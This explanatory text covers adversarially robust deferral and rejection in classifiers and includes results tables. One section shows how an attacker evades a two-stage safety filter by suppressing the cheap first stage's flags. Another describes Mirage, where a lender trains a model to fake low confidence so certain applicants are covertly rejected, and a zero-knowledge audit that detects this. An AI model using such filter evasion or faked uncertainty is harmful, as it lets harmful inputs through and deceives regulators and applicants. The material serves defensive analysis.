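L(s/ρ, j) + ν × max over x′ of ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖.

L is an ordinary classification loss that decreases as j's score rises, s is the rejector's scores, and ρ rescales them. Δ(x, j) lists j's lead over each of the other scores, so the second term, weighted by ν, measures how much an attack within the budget can change these leads. The full loss gives a destination more weight when the alternatives to it are more costly.

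Montreuil and colleagues proved that training on this kind of loss leads towards the best possible rejector under attack. Suppose the rejector's training loss is within 0.10 of its minimum and the main model's expected cost is within 0.05 of its own. With the logistic version of the loss and a flexible enough class of rejectors and models, the system's adversarial deferral loss is then within 0.05 + 0.69 × 0.10, or about 0.12, of the best achievable. This bound applies to the average loss after successful training, so an attacker may still be able to redirect a particular input.

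*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to systems that learn to classify and defer at the same time. In these systems, an attacker can change the label, where the input is sent, or both. The table gives the worst result among the attacks in each test. The CIFAR-10 and skin-image tests used an attack budget of 8/255.

| Test | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Robust training, no attack | Robust training, worst attack |
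|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two-stage (accuracy) | 72.8% | 13.4% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| House prices, two-stage (error) | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Object detection, two-stage (mean average precision) | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, one-stage (accuracy) | 82.7% | 19.8% | 75.6% | 52.0% |
| Skin images, one-stage (accuracy) | 83.4% | 27.1% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the most damaging attack on the ordinary system sent images to the weak expert. With robust training, accuracy under that attack was 64.8%, and the untargeted attack became the most damaging instead.

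These gains are large, but the two-stage results assume that the attack doesn't affect the experts' own answers. That is reasonable for a doctor who examines the patient, but much less so for a model that receives the altered image, as the large classifier's loss of accuracy in Gu and colleagues' tests shows. The results also measure answer quality without limiting how many inputs each expert receives, so an operator still needs a plan for overload.

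The one-stage method also takes a lot of computation to train, because it searches for a separate attack towards every class and every expert. With ten classes, three experts and ten steps per search, each training image takes 131 passes through the network instead of one. Montreuil, Yu and their co-authors compared it only with undefended systems, so the results don't show how much better it is than ordinary adversarial training adapted to the same task.

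### What the first stage lets through

Safety filters can use escalation too. A first stage that takes little compute checks every input, and a second stage that needs more compute checks only the inputs the first one flags. The filter blocks an input only if both stages flag it.

Suppose the second stage uses 20 times as much compute as the first. If the first flags 10% of ordinary inputs, the average compute per input is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units, compared with 20 for running the second stage on everything. False alarms also fall. If the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of the ordinary inputs it receives, the filter blocks only 0.1% of all ordinary inputs. Forcing a false alarm becomes harder because the attacker has to mislead both stages.

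For harmful inputs, the multiplication works against the defender:

share blocked = share the first stage flags × share of those that the second stage blocks.

If the first stage flags 95% of harmful inputs and the second blocks 99% of those, the filter blocks 94% of harmful inputs. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise this above 95%. If an attack reduces the share that the first stage flags to 60%, the filter can block at most 60%.

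Adding a first stage that takes little compute can never make such a filter harder to evade. Any altered input that would get past the second stage still gets through, whether or not the first stage flags it. The attacker can now also get inputs through by keeping the first stage from flagging them. Suppose that, among 1,000 harmful inputs, the attacker can get 100 past the second stage and can keep 80 from being flagged. Between 100 and 180 then get through, depending on how many inputs are in both groups.

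The first stage therefore needs the strictest limit on misses. If the requirement lets an attacker get at most 5% of harmful inputs through, the first stage has to flag at least 95% of them even after the attacker makes the worst change the budget allows, and more if the second stage is imperfect. False alarms matter less at this stage, so its threshold should be low, even though it will then flag many harmless inputs. The developer then has to plan for forced escalation, which would raise the average cost in the example from 3 units to 21.

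An operator can estimate ordinary misses by sending a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second stage, but this offers little protection against a careful attacker. If an attacker gets 50 harmful inputs past the first stage and the operator samples one unflagged input in 1,000, the chance of catching any of them is about 5%.

### Uneven rejection across groups

A reject option can cause harm even without an attacker. Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that selective classification can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as it raises average accuracy. This can happen when the confidence score is worse at separating errors from correct predictions for one group than for another. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

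| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 90% | 80% | 89% |
| Inputs accepted | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Correct among those accepted | 784 | 28 | 812 |
| Accuracy among those accepted | 98% | 70% | 96.7% |

Rejection raises overall accuracy by almost eight percentage points but widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 28. For group B, the accepted answers are less accurate than the full set, because the classifier makes many of its errors on that group with high confidence. A stricter threshold for group B might make this worse, since it could remove more right answers than wrong ones. The score itself needs to improve, perhaps with more training data from that group.

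The system also rejects 60% of group B and only 11% of group A. If the reviewers are good and quick, people in group B may get better answers than the classifier would have given them. If the queue is long, most of the delay falls on group B, and an attack that overloads the reviewers affects that group most. An operator should therefore measure coverage, selective risk, review delay and the error rate after review separately for each group.

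### Uncertainty that the operator fakes

The operator may want certain inputs to be rejected. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without regulators seeing that it turns them down. It makes its model report low confidence for these applicants, then sends them through a long review that discourages them from continuing.

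The Mirage method fine-tunes the model normally on everyone except the people it targets. For them, it trains towards the same kind of mixture that CCAT uses for altered images, with a small weight b on the true class and the rest spread evenly over all the classes. With two classes and b = 0.2, the true class gets 60% and the other gets 40%. The label is still right, but an 80% confidence threshold would reject the applicant.

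In one test, Mirage targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before Mirage and 91.8% after it. Its accuracy on the targeted group went from 93.6% to 93.7%, so an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong.

Checking the model's calibration exposes the lender's false uncertainty. A model is often wrong when it is truly uncertain, but this one was right about 94% of the time on people for whom it reported low confidence. Across all applicants, the expected calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but among predictions near the targeted confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.4 percentage points. That gap would have been larger if the range had contained only the targeted people.

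A lender could still give an auditor false confidence figures, or refuse to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The lender commits to its model, which prevents it from substituting another during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
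3. The lender proves that its reported probabilities come from running the committed model on those cases.
4. The proof sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and checks that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a public limit.
5. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per reference case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For a larger network that predicted age from photographs of faces, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days.

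The audit works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people, whom the auditor may not be able to identify in advance. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases. A lender can choose a larger b, which makes the fake uncertainty harder to detect but also harder to separate from ordinary confidence. Because models can be badly calibrated by accident, a failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, and the auditor has to investigate further.

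A well-calibrated model can pass the audit even if the lender sets an unreasonably strict threshold or makes the review needlessly difficult. Regulators therefore also need to know how many people in each group the system rejects, how long their reviews take and how many eventually get a loan.
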